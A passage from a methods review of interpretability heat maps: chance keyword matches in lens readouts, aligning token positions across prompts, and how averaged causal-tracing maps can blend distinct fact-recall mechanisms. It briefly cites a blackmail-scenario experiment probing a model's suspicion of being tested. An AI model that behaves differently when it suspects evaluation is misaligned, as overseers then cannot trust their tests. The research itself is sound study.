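The expected number of appearances for one random keyword is $5{,}000 \times 10 / 100{,}000 = 0.5$, and the chance that it appears somewhere on the map is 39%. An author looking for signs of deception might accept any of twenty words, such as *fake*, *fraud*, *trick*, *lie*, *hidden* and fifteen similar ones. That author could expect ten matches on a map of pure noise, and would almost certainly find at least one.

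Neither assumption holds for real lenses. Every cell lists exactly ten tokens, so the average number of appearances per vocabulary token is still 0.5, but individual tokens can be far from that average. If 1,000 common tokens filled 90% of the places, each of them would appear 45 times on average, and each of the others about 0.05 times. The author's keyword could belong to either group.

There are signs that some words score highly more easily than others. Gurnee and colleagues extended the J-lens to words that span several tokens, and found that a small set of words ranked near the top on a large share of transcripts where they didn't seem relevant. They removed those words from the vocabulary. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda suggests that English tokens may have somewhat larger vectors in the model's output table. Their scores would then vary more, and a list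 of the highest scores would favour them.

The topic of the text has a much larger effect on how often a keyword appears. When Claude models described their own stream of consciousness, *thinking* was in the top ten at 58% of the combinations of position and layer that Gurnee and colleagues examined. If the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens and all of them appeared equally often, the figure would be 0.01%. Most authors choose keywords that suit the topic of the prompt, so a calculation based on random tokens will understate how often their keywords appear without the claimed mechanism. The better comparison is with control keywords that fit the topic equally well.

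Related words also rise together in the readout. In one of the word-list experiments, the model had read only "shark" when *whale*, *fish*, *swimming*, *submarine* and *ocean* appeared. Someone who had pinned *whale* as a keyword would have found it, though nothing in the text was about whales. Rows for related words are therefore not independent evidence, and five dark ones may reflect a single direction in the activations.

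Neighbouring cells are similar too. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the same token stays at the top across nearby positions more often than it does when they shuffle the positions. This doesn't change the expected number of appearances, but it groups them together. If appearances came in blocks of 25 cells, a random keyword would appear on about 2% of maps instead of 39%, where it would form a solid dark patch. Readers tend to take such a patch as a sign of a real pattern, though here it would come from a single chance event.

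### Fixing keywords in advance

Keywords are safest when the task determines them. In the arithmetic map, the order of operations fixes the intermediate results, so the researchers had little freedom to pick rows that happened to be dark.

Gurnee and colleagues used the same principle to compare the J-lens with two other lenses. They assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output, and chose one position to examine in each prompt. They counted a concept as recovered if it was among the top $k$ tokens at any layer at that position. Restricting the search to one position removes most of the accidental successes. On the map with 50 layers, it reduces the number of cells searched from 5,000 to 50 and the expected number of chance appearances from 0.5 to 0.005.

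A list fixed in advance can't reveal anything the author didn't think of. Nobody would have listed *injection* before reading the transcript in which Claude ignored fabricated search results. The list also has to include the right spellings and word fragments, as the *automne* example showed.

Authors can keep the benefits of browsing if they choose keywords on one set of prompts and test them on another. They can divide the prompts at random, explore the first half freely, write down the keywords and the layers and positions where they expect them, and then make the maps for the second half once. *Position* (2026), which argues that interpretability researchers should study how models develop during training, also says that an interpretation that identifies a real mechanism should predict behaviour beyond the examples that suggested it. It calls for new prompts that keep the supposed mechanism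 but break misleading shortcuts in the data, since those shortcuts would still work on a fresh sample of the same prompts.

In the blackmail experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used the same six prompts to choose which directions to remove and to test the effect of removing them. They searched the prompts' maps for tokens that reached the top 20 in any cell, and kept 28 that in their judgement clearly expressed suspicion of a test, from *fake* to the fragment *evalu*. They print the rule and the whole list. Removing these tokens' directions changed the model's behaviour, but that doesn't show whether the same 28 tokens would capture a model's suspicion in a different scenario.

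An automatic rule can choose the keywords in place of the author, but new data is still needed to check the result. Gurnee and colleagues charted what the model represents while describing its experience by showing the 20 tokens whose frequency had increased most compared with prompts on other subjects. This rule stops an author from picking words that suit a story. But the 20 largest increases in any sample are partly due to chance, so they would probably be somewhat smaller on new responses.

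### Success in any cell

If a prompt counts as a success whenever the keyword appears in any cell, longer prompts succeed more easily. Doubling the length of the text doubles the expected number of chance appearances, even though the mechanism is the same. Accepting several words, alternative spellings and looser rank cut-offs multiplies that number further. With a cut-off at rank 25 instead of rank 10, one random keyword is expected to appear 1.25 times by chance on the map of 5,000 cells.

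A rule that accepts the target at any layer and position can still be sound if it is strict in other ways. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told models to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence. For concepts and sums, they counted a trial as a success if the target reached rank 1 at any layer and position. Requiring rank 1 reduces the expected number of chance appearances across 5,000 cells to 0.05. The measured success rate was close to zero when models were not told to think about the target, so accepting any location did little harm in that experiment.

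In another experiment, the researchers were lenient about both location and wording. They used nine prompts in which a user mentioned a bereavement in passing, and recorded the best rank that *sorry*, *loss*, *grief* or *sympathy* reached anywhere in the user's message. This rule would make almost any model look sympathetic, so a map of one model alone would have been hard to interpret. They applied it both to a model trained as an assistant and to the same model before that training, and the words ranked higher in the trained one. Because the rule was equally lenient for both models, it can't by itself explain the difference. Counting how many cells contain the keyword is another way to avoid the problem, and statistical corrections for testing many cells can also help.

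### Disclosure in published work

Interpretability papers often relied on chosen examples even before language models became the field's main subject. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020, each introducing a method for explaining machine-learning models. They found that 33% evaluated the method only with anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked convincing. 58% used a quantitative test and 22% ran a user study, and some did both. The share that relied only on anecdotes was falling.

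These figures are old and cover many kinds of model, so they don't give a rate for today's heat maps. The concern remains, though. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, observes that many current findings about the internals of models rest on small sets of examples or qualitative judgement, though it doesn't count them.

Authors can keep the vivid example and present the evidence alongside it, as Gurnee and colleagues do in their test of verbal report. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. At the colon just before the answer, the J-lens showed *Soccer*, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the lens direction for *Soccer* with the one for *Rugby*, the model answered "Rugby".

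They then repeated the test across fourteen categories, including languages, countries and animals. They drew the replacement at random from the same category, so that they couldn't choose one that made the result look better. They also left out any word already among the model's ten most likely answers, to exclude easy cases in which the model was likely to produce the new word anyway.

The researchers used the same set-up to test whether the lens directions have a special role in what the model reports. For each concept, they asked the model to talk about it, recorded the activation, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The combination held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They then scaled everything to the same size, repeated the swaps, and counted a swap as successful when the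 new concept was among the model's five most likely answers.

| What they swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The lens direction for the word itself | 88% |
| The part of the concept's vector that lens directions reproduce | 59% |
| The remainder of the vector | 5% |

When the researchers also held the relevant lens directions at their original values, the 5% fell to zero. The chart gives each rate a 95% Wilson interval, a type of confidence interval for percentages that remains reliable in small samples. It also shows a dot for every category, so readers can check whether a few categories account for the result. The intervals describe uncertainty about swaps like these in the fourteen categories the researchers chose, but not in other categories. The success criterion is also easier to meet than the example suggests, because the table counts a word in fifth place as a success, whereas "Rugby"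 became the model's actual answer.

Their comparison of the three lenses similarly begins with readouts from six prompts, which they say they chose to illustrate where the methods other than the J-lens fail. On some of these prompts, the logit lens gives mostly noise while the J-lens gives a coherent sequence. They then report measurements on six larger sets. The J-lens does best on all six, but its lead over the logit lens is modest on two. Someone who had seen only the readouts would have expected a wider gap.

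In the experiment on Chinese tokens that seem to mark ambiguous text, Nanda printed pairs of responses without and with the intervention. In one pair, the model recognised a pun about boiled eggs without the intervention but praised the nutritional value of eggs with it. Nanda says he chose these responses to be illustrative, not at random. They therefore show what the effect can look like, while the 50 responses per prompt are needed to show how often it happens.

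He notes that he chose the six prompts for the tokens' prominence, "but not for causal effect". If he had tried many prompts and kept those on which the intervention worked, that selection would have inflated the measured effect. Because he selected on the readout instead, the result covers only prompts where these tokens stand out, but the effect on those prompts could still have been zero. Six hand-picked prompts can't establish how common the effect is even among such prompts, but readers can see from his note which part of the result the selection could have distorted.

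## Aligning positions across prompts of different length

An author with several hundred prompts can't average their maps before deciding which position in one prompt corresponds to which position in another. Take these two, and treat each word as one token:

- "The Space Needle is located in the city of"
- "The headquarters of the company Mitsubishi Electric is in"

Token 7 is "the" in the first prompt, a minor word well after the subject, and "Electric" in the second, where it completes the subject's name, so the mean of the two cells describes neither token. Both prompts have nine tokens, so equal length doesn't solve the problem. Real tokenizers make alignment harder because they split some names into several pieces and leave others whole.

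### Templates, counting and stretching

The simplest solution is to write every prompt from one template and allow only words that take up the same number of tokens. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts like this to study circuits, the sets of connections inside a model that carry out a task. Every prompt has the form "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model should finish the second year with a number above 41. Only the noun and the years change. In GPT-2 small, each noun is one token and each start year is two, "17" and "41", so a column holds the same kind of word in every prompt.

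A template that works for one tokenizer may fail for another. Llama-3-8B splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so a prompt that stops after "17" ends in a fragment the model has presumably never had to continue. The model produced white space instead of a number and scored 0% on the task, compared with 100% for GPT-2 small, so Haklay and colleagues left it out.

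If prompts vary in length, the author can count positions from the start or from the end. Counting from the start aligns everything before the first part that varies, and counting from the end aligns everything after the last part that varies. In "[name] was born in the city of", counting from the end aligns the six words after the name and the name's final token, however long the name is, while counting from the start aligns only the name's first token. If a prompt has two variable parts, neither method reliably aligns the text between them.

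Stretching puts every prompt on a scale from 0 (first token) to 1 (last token) by placing token $t$ of $n$ at $(t-1)/(n-1)$. With a one-token name, the birthplace prompt has seven tokens, and "born" is at 2/6, or 0.33. With a four-token name, it has ten tokens, and the last token of the name is at 3/9, also 0.33, so stretching aligns a verb with the end of a name. Stretching does suit claims about progress through a text, such as whether *halfway* ranks high midway through a count, because each column is then meant to represent a fraction of the text.

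### Grouping by role

A *role* is what a position does in its prompt, such as ending the subject's name. Meng and colleagues averaged their causal traces by role, and Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, spell out the six categories:

| Role | "The Space Needle is located in the city of" | "The headquarters of the company Mitsubishi Electric is in" | "Tokyo is the capital of" |
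|---|---|---|---|
| First subject token | The | Mitsubishi | Tokyo |
| Middle subject tokens | Space | none | none |
| Last subject token | Needle | Electric | Tokyo |
| First subsequent token | is | is | is |
| Further tokens | located, in, the, city | none | the, capital |
| Last token | of | in | of |

The six roles don't cover words before the subject, such as "The headquarters of the company". Causal tracing can leave these words out because the experimenter corrupts only the subject. Activations before it are the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so their indirect effect is zero. In a J-lens map, the words before the subject have their own readouts, so an author who borrows the six roles should add a column for them.

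More complicated prompts need more roles. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied ATLAS, a system that retrieves a document and gives it to a language model along with the question. They wanted to know when the model copies its answer from the document and when it relies on what it learned in training. For their causal traces they divided each input into eleven parts:

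1. the question
2. the beginning of the context (the retrieved text)
3. the first subject token
4. the middle subject tokens
5. the last subject token
6. the context in between
7. the first object token
8. the middle object tokens
9. the last object token
10. the rest of the context
11. the last token

Here the object is the answer, such as "Tehran" in "The capital of Iran is Tehran." The columns divide the context much more finely than the question. A question such as "What is the capital of Iran?" also names the subject, but all its tokens go into one column, so the averaged map can't show whether "Iran" matters more than "What" in the question.

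The list also suggests a fixed order, but in three of the 27 context templates the object comes first, as in "[object] is the father of [subject]". ATLAS processes its input in both directions, which makes this less of a problem. In a left-to-right model, a column that pooled the two orders would mix object tokens that can contain information about the subject with ones that can't.

An author can leave some tokens without a role. In another task that Haklay and colleagues discuss, the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the answer is "Mary". The researchers who introduced the task identified five single-token roles by hand: the name that is the answer, the first mention of the other name, the token after that, the second mention, and the end of the prompt. These were enough to build a circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour, so the rest of the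 sentence could vary.

### Cells that pool several tokens or none

Unlike the other columns, "middle" and "further" can each hold several tokens from one prompt. The author has to reduce their effects to one number, and the choice of method can change what the column shows. Suppose one prompt has four tokens in the "further" column, with effects of 0, 0, 0.6 and 0, and another has twelve, with effects of 0.05 each. Summing gives 0.6 for both prompts, averaging gives 0.15 and 0.05, and taking the maximum gives 0.6 and 0.05.

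| Rule for the pooled cell | Four tokens, one strong | Twelve tokens, all weak |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Taking the mean across a span dilutes a strong effect at one token, and the sum can be the same for one strong effect as for many weak ones. The maximum separates these cases, but it favours long spans when the values are noisy, because the largest of twelve random numbers tends to exceed the largest of four. With keyword ranks, a sum makes no sense, and a single rank of 20,000 can dominate a mean. Taking the best rank avoids this but gives long spans more chances of an accidental match, as does accepting a keyword in any cell.

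Summing also lets positive and negative effects cancel. Haklay and colleagues tested how much this matters when each connection's scores are summed over all positions in a prompt. They ranked the connections in GPT-2 small by importance, once from signed sums and once from absolute values. Among the top 1% of connections, the two lists differed by 17.1%, whereas lists that used the same rule on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%. Pooling within a short span is less drastic than pooling a whole prompt, but a pale "further" cell can still contain two strong effects of opposite sign.

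The result also depends on whether the author averages within each prompt first. If one prompt has a single further token at 0.6 and another has nine at 0, averaging the two prompt means gives 0.30. Pooling all ten tokens gives 0.06, because the longer prompt then counts nine times as much.

A two-token name has no middle token, so its prompt has an empty cell in the middle-token column. The average can either leave that prompt out or count it as zero. If 25 of 100 prompts have middle tokens, with an effect of 0.4 each, the column shows 0.40 if the other 75 are left out and 0.10 if they count as zero. The 0.40 is usually more useful, because it measures the effect of middle tokens where they exist. But it comes only from the 25 prompts with long names, while the neighbouring columns average all 100, so a difference between columns could reflect a difference between long-named and short-named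 subjects.

A one-token name such as "Tokyo" is both the first and the last subject token. Entering it in both columns copies any last-token effect into the first-token column, so the author should say how the map handles such names.

### How misalignment hides a peak

Suppose each prompt has an effect of 1.0 at the last token of a name and 0 everywhere else, and the names are one, two, three or four tokens long in equal numbers. The author lines up the prompts by the first token of the name:

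| Length of name | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two tokens | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three tokens | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Four tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Average** | **0.25** | **0.25** | **0.25** | **0.25** |

The zeros to the right of the short names come from the words that follow them. In each prompt, only the last token of the name contributes, but the averaged map has a faint band four columns wide, so a reader might wrongly conclude that every part of a name contributes a little. If the author aligns the same maps by the last token of the name, the average is 1.0 in that column and 0 in the rest.

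The map shows a different false pattern if the author keeps the first-token alignment but leaves out any word beyond the end of the name. Column 1 still averages over all the prompts and shows 0.25. Column 2 now covers only names with at least two tokens, and one third of those end there, so it shows 0.33. Column 3 shows 0.50 and column 4 shows 1.0. The effect now appears to build up steadily over the name, which again happens in none of the prompts.

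Last-token alignment works here because the effect is at the last token. An effect at the first token would give a sharp peak under first-token alignment and a smear under last-token alignment. Choosing an alignment therefore means guessing where the mechanism acts. Results from Meng and colleagues suggest that averaging loses some information even when the guess is good. When they restored a run of MLP outputs at the best location in each prompt, the average probability of the right answer rose from 8.47% after corruption to 23.6%. The best single cell of the averaged map reached 15.0%. Part of the gap arises because chance variation raises the best of many cells in each prompt. The rest comes from prompts whose peaks are at other layers or positions.

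### Finding roles in free-form text

Researchers know where the subject is in a prompt built from a template, but they have to find it in ordinary text. Saynova and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia as examples of a model continuing a text rather than recalling a fact. They kept only sentences that began with the subject of the article, so they knew where to add the noise and could reuse the six roles. They also dropped any sentence where the word to be predicted began with a capital letter or a number, because predicting it might have involved recalling a fact.

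Haklay and colleagues wanted to handle more variation. They define a *schema* as an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole prompt. "War" and "Black Plague" can both fill the span "Subject", although one is longer than the other. To combine prompts, they add up the scores within each span and then average over prompts. They do this for connections between positions, but the same rule applied to the cells of a map would be

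$$\bar S(r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\ \sum_{t\in r(x)} S(t,x)$$

where $r(x)$ is the set of positions that fill span $r$ in prompt $x$, $S(t,x)$ is the effect at position $t$, and $N$ is the number of prompts.

Writing schemas by hand is slow, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them. It received three groups of five prompts, wrote a schema for each group, and merged the three into one. It then tried to apply the merged schema to the sample prompts, with up to three attempts at each. If it failed on 20% or more of them, the process started again. Once a schema passed, the model labelled every prompt in the dataset, and the researchers accepted the result if at least 90% of the labellings were valid, meaning that the spans came in the right order and each token belonged to exactly one. They discarded the invalid labellings and allowed empty spans as a last resort.

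In a second version, the researchers also gave the language model information about which tokens mattered to the model under study. They used gradients to estimate each token's influence on the answer in each prompt, and marked the tokens with more than an equal share of the total. A token role that was marked in many prompts was supposed to get its own span. On the task about years, the schema written without these marks put all four digits of the start year in one span, while the schema written with them separated the first two digits from the last two, as human experts had done. The answer has to exceed the last two digits, so a single span for the year would hide the most important distinction.

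They tested the schemas by building circuits from 500 prompts and checking how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on another 500. Circuits that distinguished between positions needed far fewer connections than circuits that ignored them. Schemas written with the marks did about as well as human ones. In the paper's main results for Llama-3-8B on the task with Mary and John, the automatic schemas did slightly better, but the difference doesn't appear significant over repeated runs. These tests show that the spans were useful for finding circuits, but they don't directly show that an averaged heat map with the same columns would be accurate.

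Valid labels can also be wrong. In the runs that the paper used, 92.4% to 100% of labellings were valid. The researchers had picked these as the most valid of three runs, and on one task validity ranged from 48.1% to 88.8% to 92.4%. Depending on the task and model, a human annotator agreed with 81.5% to 100% of the span labels on average. The researchers kept valid but incorrect labellings because they had no general way to filter them out automatically. In a heat map, a wrong label puts one word's value in another word's column. If the decisive token is mislabelled in 10% of prompts, a peak of 1.0 drops to 0.9 and the missing 0.1 appears in other columns, where it could be mistaken for a second, weaker site.

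Choosing columns from the model's own gradients isolates tokens that already looked important. The schema and the map should therefore come from different prompts, as with keywords.

A schema's spans must also appear in the same order in every prompt. The answer, Mary, comes before the other name in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" but after it in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Haklay and colleagues treated these as separate datasets with separate schemas. Merging both names into one span would have allowed a single schema, but it would also have mixed the signals from the two names.

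### What disappears when only template prompts remain

Every method above works better on regular prompts, which gives authors a reason to discard irregular ones. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only queries that begin with the subject. A clean averaged map of such queries can't show whether the same pattern holds when the subject comes late or a pronoun replaces it, so those cases need a separate test.

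Length limits exclude particular kinds of words. For a test of gender bias, Haklay and colleagues used 32 professions, all single tokens, such as "nurse" and "sheriff". Tokenizers tend to keep common words whole and split rare ones, so this rule favours common words. The averaged map also has no column that could show any process the model may use to assemble a name from several tokens.

Authors often filter prompts by accuracy as well. Farahani and Johansson replaced retrieved documents with one-sentence templates to make the contexts comparable, and report similar results on real documents. They then kept only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without the context. The remaining 1,246 prompts are spread unevenly over 27 relations, eight of which have 101 prompts each, while "father" has three. On the task with Mary and John, Haklay and colleagues likewise kept only prompts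 that the model got right. When the answer's name came first, GPT-2 small was right on 92.5% of prompts and Llama-3-8B on 71.7%. The two models' averages therefore cover different sets of prompts, which could explain part of any difference between them. Publishing the number of prompts before and after each filter, with a few rejected examples, lets readers judge how narrow the final set is.

### Checking the alignment

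The number of prompts contributing to each column should appear on the map or next to it. In the version of the name example that leaves out words beyond the name, 1,000 prompts would give counts of 1,000, 750, 500 and 250. From these counts, a reader could see that the rising values come from a shrinking group of prompts. Pooled columns should also show the number of tokens.

Repeating the average with a second alignment tests the guess about where the mechanism acts. If a band four columns wide under first-token alignment becomes a single peak under last-token alignment, the width came from the varying lengths of the names. If both maps are smeared, the effect may be in the middle of the name or at different places in different prompts. In the first version of the example, the sum over the name's columns is 1.0 under both alignments, so the claim that the name matters holds even if the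 exact location is in doubt. Trying many alignments and printing only the sharpest map is another undisclosed selection.

The author should also look at single-prompt maps with the original words still on the axis, preferably for prompts drawn at random. Meng and colleagues print several in which the last subject token isn't decisive. For "Windows Media Player", the word "Windows" triggers the recall of the manufacturer. For "Madame de Montesson", the model seems to get the place of death mainly from "Madame". In another prompt, the prediction that someone plays the piano appears to come from the word "performing", which isn't part of the name. They chose these maps to illustrate exceptions, not to show how common the exceptions are. In the averaged map, each exception only makes the column for the last subject token slightly paler.

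## Averaging the maps and checking for mixed mechanisms

Averaging is simple once the columns line up, but the result can mislead if the model handles some prompts in one way and others in another. The averaged map then blends the two mechanisms and may look like a single one that operates on every prompt. There is a well-documented case in research on how language models complete facts.

### The averaged fact-recall map of 2022

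In 2022, Meng and colleagues published causal traces of single prompts about people, a company and a brand. In these examples, restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the name was decisive in recovering the answer. For their averaged map, they took facts and templates from CounterFact, a dataset they had built, and let the model continue each text. They kept the texts in which the model named the right answer before any other capitalised word, then drew 1,000 of them at random.

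Against the average drop of about 18.5 percentage points caused by the corruption, these are the average indirect effects at the most important places:

| What they restored | Position | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| One whole activation, layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 points |
| Ten layers of MLP output | Last subject token | 6.6 points |
| Ten layers of attention output | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
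| Ten layers of attention output, around layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | about 8.0 points |

The averaged map has two dark regions, which Meng and colleagues called the early site, at the last subject token, and the late site, at the end of the prompt. The early site was their discovery. They had expected the late site, since restoring the final vector at the last token brings back the original prediction by construction.

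Meng and colleagues then tested what the MLPs contributed at the last subject token. They restored an activation at that token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Activations in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values produced no such change. So the low layers seem to depend on later MLPs to turn a name into information useful for the answer. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

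Besides "Windows Media Player", their published exceptions include "Mitsubishi Electric", where "Mitsubishi" had a strong effect and "Electric" didn't, and a prompt in which no token in the name stood out. Neither these examples nor the 95% confidence intervals around the averages show how many of the 1,000 prompts don't fit the average pattern. The intervals confirm that the peaks are higher than the neighbouring cells by more than chance would explain, which could be true even if many prompts had no peak.

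The same averaged pattern has since appeared in other models. Meng and colleagues found it in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both sites in all four models it examined, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, where the early peak was weaker. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) calls the method a central framework for interpretability. But if the prompts mix several mechanisms, the same mixture could produce the same average in every model.

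A successful edit in the middle layers is weak evidence for the averaged map. If a fact is stored where the map is darkest, changing the weights there should change the fact most easily, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing results barely predicted where edits would succeed. Even for the type of edit with the strongest positive relationship, tracing effects explained only 3% of the variance in success. The traces could still be correct, because finding where information passes through a model and finding the best place to overwrite it may be different problems.

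### What a 2024 reanalysis reproduced and disputed

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the causal tracing with Meng and colleagues' settings. They were sceptical that MLP weights store knowledge, and looked at both individual and averaged traces.

Niu and colleagues' average for facts reproduced the main result, with MLPs prominent at the early site and attention at the late one, but it also showed a weaker MLP effect at the late site. They had already seen MLPs matter at both sites in an individual trace that Meng and colleagues had printed as an example of the common pattern. Niu and colleagues concluded that this trace was not a negligible anomaly and that the division of labour was less stable than Meng and colleagues had thought.

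The weak late effect in the average is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the same average could come from a small late MLP effect in every prompt or a large one in a minority of prompts. Niu and colleagues write that many factual traces lack a clear division, and a count of those traces would have settled the question.

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) also suggests that late MLPs matter on at least some factual prompts. It traced questions with several correct answers, which the model had to list one after another. MLPs had their largest effects in early layers at the subject and in late layers at the last token, where they may help promote an answer. But listing answers is a different task from completing a single fact, and late MLPs could matter more for listing.

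Niu and colleagues also traced grammatical choices. In sentences like "Tracy praises those lucky guys", where the noun has to agree with "those", the early MLP site and the late attention site didn't appear. The two sites were also less distinct for subject-verb agreement, where the strongest MLP effects came at layers 30 to 35, later than the strongest attention effects at about layer 25.

On its own, the grammar result could support Meng and colleagues, since choosing between "guy" and "guys" shouldn't require a mechanism for recalling facts. Niu and colleagues reject this reading because they also found factual prompts without the division. The dispute is therefore about differences among factual prompts, which an average over all of them can't show.

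### Four ways to complete a sentence

A model can give the right answer without knowing the fact. Saynova and colleagues use the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model might complete with "Sweden" because it knows about the author or because the name sounds Swedish. They developed a method called PRISM to separate such cases, and applied it to GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. It sorts prompts into four scenarios:

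| Scenario | Example for GPT-2 XL | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" *Singapore* | Well-known subject, correct and consistent answer, no shortcut detected |
| Heuristics recall | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" *Japan* | Invented subject, consistent answer, exactly one kind of shortcut detected |
| Guesswork | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" *Russia* | Little-known real subject, answer of the right type but inconsistent |
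| Generic language modelling | "Walker added an immense amount of material to the" *book* | Wikipedia sentence whose next word doesn't begin with a capital or a number |

To measure consistency, the researchers asked the same question in several wordings and looked at the model's three most likely answers to each. An answer counted as consistent if it appeared for at least five wordings, and as a guess if it appeared for only one. Answers that appeared for two, three or four wordings went into neither group. The researchers counted a subject as well known if its Wikipedia page had more than 1,000 views in 2019, because models are more likely to have memorised facts about popular subjects.

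They looked for three kinds of shortcut. The first was overlap between the name and the answer, as when the model completes "San Salcos, the capital of" with "Sal". The second was relying on the sound of a person's name. To detect this, they asked the model where the name was common and checked whether its reply matched its original answer. The third was a prompt that suggests an answer regardless of the subject. They tested for this by replacing the subject with a word like "He" or "It" and checking whether the original answer was still among the ten most likely.

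The researchers traced 1,000 prompts from each scenario, and the four averaged maps differed. Exact recall had a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token, as Meng and colleagues would predict. In generic language modelling, the MLPs at that token were not critical, and late layers at the last token mattered most. These layers were also decisive for guesswork, but their peak was much smaller in exact recall. Heuristics recall had no decisive position, though the last subject token mattered somewhat more than in generic text. The two Llama models gave essentially the same results.

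A second method also separated the scenarios. Saynova and colleagues blocked the last position from reading the subject's positions and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. It fell by about 80% in exact recall, 40% in guesswork and 7% in generic language modelling. Geva and colleagues had earlier reported a fall of 60% on CounterFact prompts. An equal mix of exact recall and guesswork would give the same figure, and Saynova and colleagues suspect that the earlier result averaged over the two.

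These results support the recall hypothesis but limit its scope. The early site is strongest on the prompts where the model most plausibly remembers the fact, but a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model remembered it.

The scenarios differ in other ways that could affect the maps. All the heuristics prompts have invented subjects, so unfamiliar names, rather than the use of shortcuts, may explain part of their map. The exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL include many rewordings of the same facts. The full set of 1,322 prompts covers only 191 facts, so the 1,000 traces are much less varied than traces of 1,000 different facts would be. The maps also depend on the model's confidence. The main results come from prompts with high answer probabilities, and when the researchers used low-probability prompts, the last token had larger effects.

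### How a third of the prompts can set the pattern

Saynova and colleagues then deliberately combined 330 prompts of exact recall, 340 of heuristics recall and 330 of guesswork, and averaged the 1,000 traces. The averaged map showed the familiar pattern, with a peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token, even though 67% of the prompts came from scenarios that didn't show this pattern when averaged separately.

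The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a single cell. Suppose 330 prompts out of 1,000 have an effect of 0.30 and the other 670 have none. The mean is

$$0.33 \times 0.30 + 0.67 \times 0 = 0.099$$

and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.090 to 0.108. No prompt has an effect anywhere in that interval. With 100,000 prompts in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to 0.098–0.100, giving a very precise estimate of a value that never occurs.

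For a whole map, each group contributes its own average multiplied by its share of the prompts. These invented numbers show what happens with two cells:

| Group | Share of prompts | Last subject token, middle layers | Last token, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 33% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Heuristics | 34% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Guesswork | 33% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **All prompts** | **100%** | **0.215** | **0.116** |

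The averaged map is darkest at the last subject token, although only the exact-recall group shows this pattern. That group dominates the average because its largest effect is much bigger than the others'. If exact recall made up 10% of the prompts and the other groups 45% each, the same model would produce a map that was slightly darker at the last token, with an average of 0.123 there and 0.118 at the last subject token.

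The mix of prompts is part of what an averaged map measures. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) includes the population of tests in its definition of the score for interventions like causal tracing, so changing that population changes the quantity being estimated.

Saynova and colleagues show that a mixed dataset can produce the familiar map, but they don't claim that the map from 2022 came from one. They did find reasons to suspect it when they examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. Their filters flagged 510 prompts where the model might have used a shortcut, and 365 with subjects so obscure that the model probably hadn't memorised the fact. Some prompts were in both groups, so about 478, or 40%, remained as candidates for exact recall.

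Even those 478 may include guesses, because CounterFact has only one wording per fact and so can't be used to measure consistency. The flagged prompts may also include facts the model recalls without a shortcut, such as the birthplace of someone with a Swedish name. The inspection therefore can't give the true proportions.

It did turn up some prompts unsuitable for a study of fact recall. Eight contained the word "not" because the model had generated part of the prompt, including one in which the expertise of a medical association is "not in the field of" medicine. In 22 others, corrupting the subject made the answer *more* likely, often because the rest of the sentence gave the answer away. Reading a random sample of prompts before averaging, or sorting them by total effect, would catch some of these problems.

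### Normalising the effects

One reason a group can dominate the average is that its answers have higher probabilities to begin with. If corruption lowers the probability of an answer from 0.90 to 0.10, a restoration can recover up to 0.80. If it lowers it from 0.06 to 0.02, there is only 0.04 to recover. Saynova and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing each indirect effect by the size of the total effect on the same prompt:

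$$\text{NIE}=\frac{P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}{\left|P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}\right|}$$

They limited the result to the range from −1 to 1. Here are three invented prompts:

| Prompt | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | Indirect effect | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.004 | 4, reduced to 1 |

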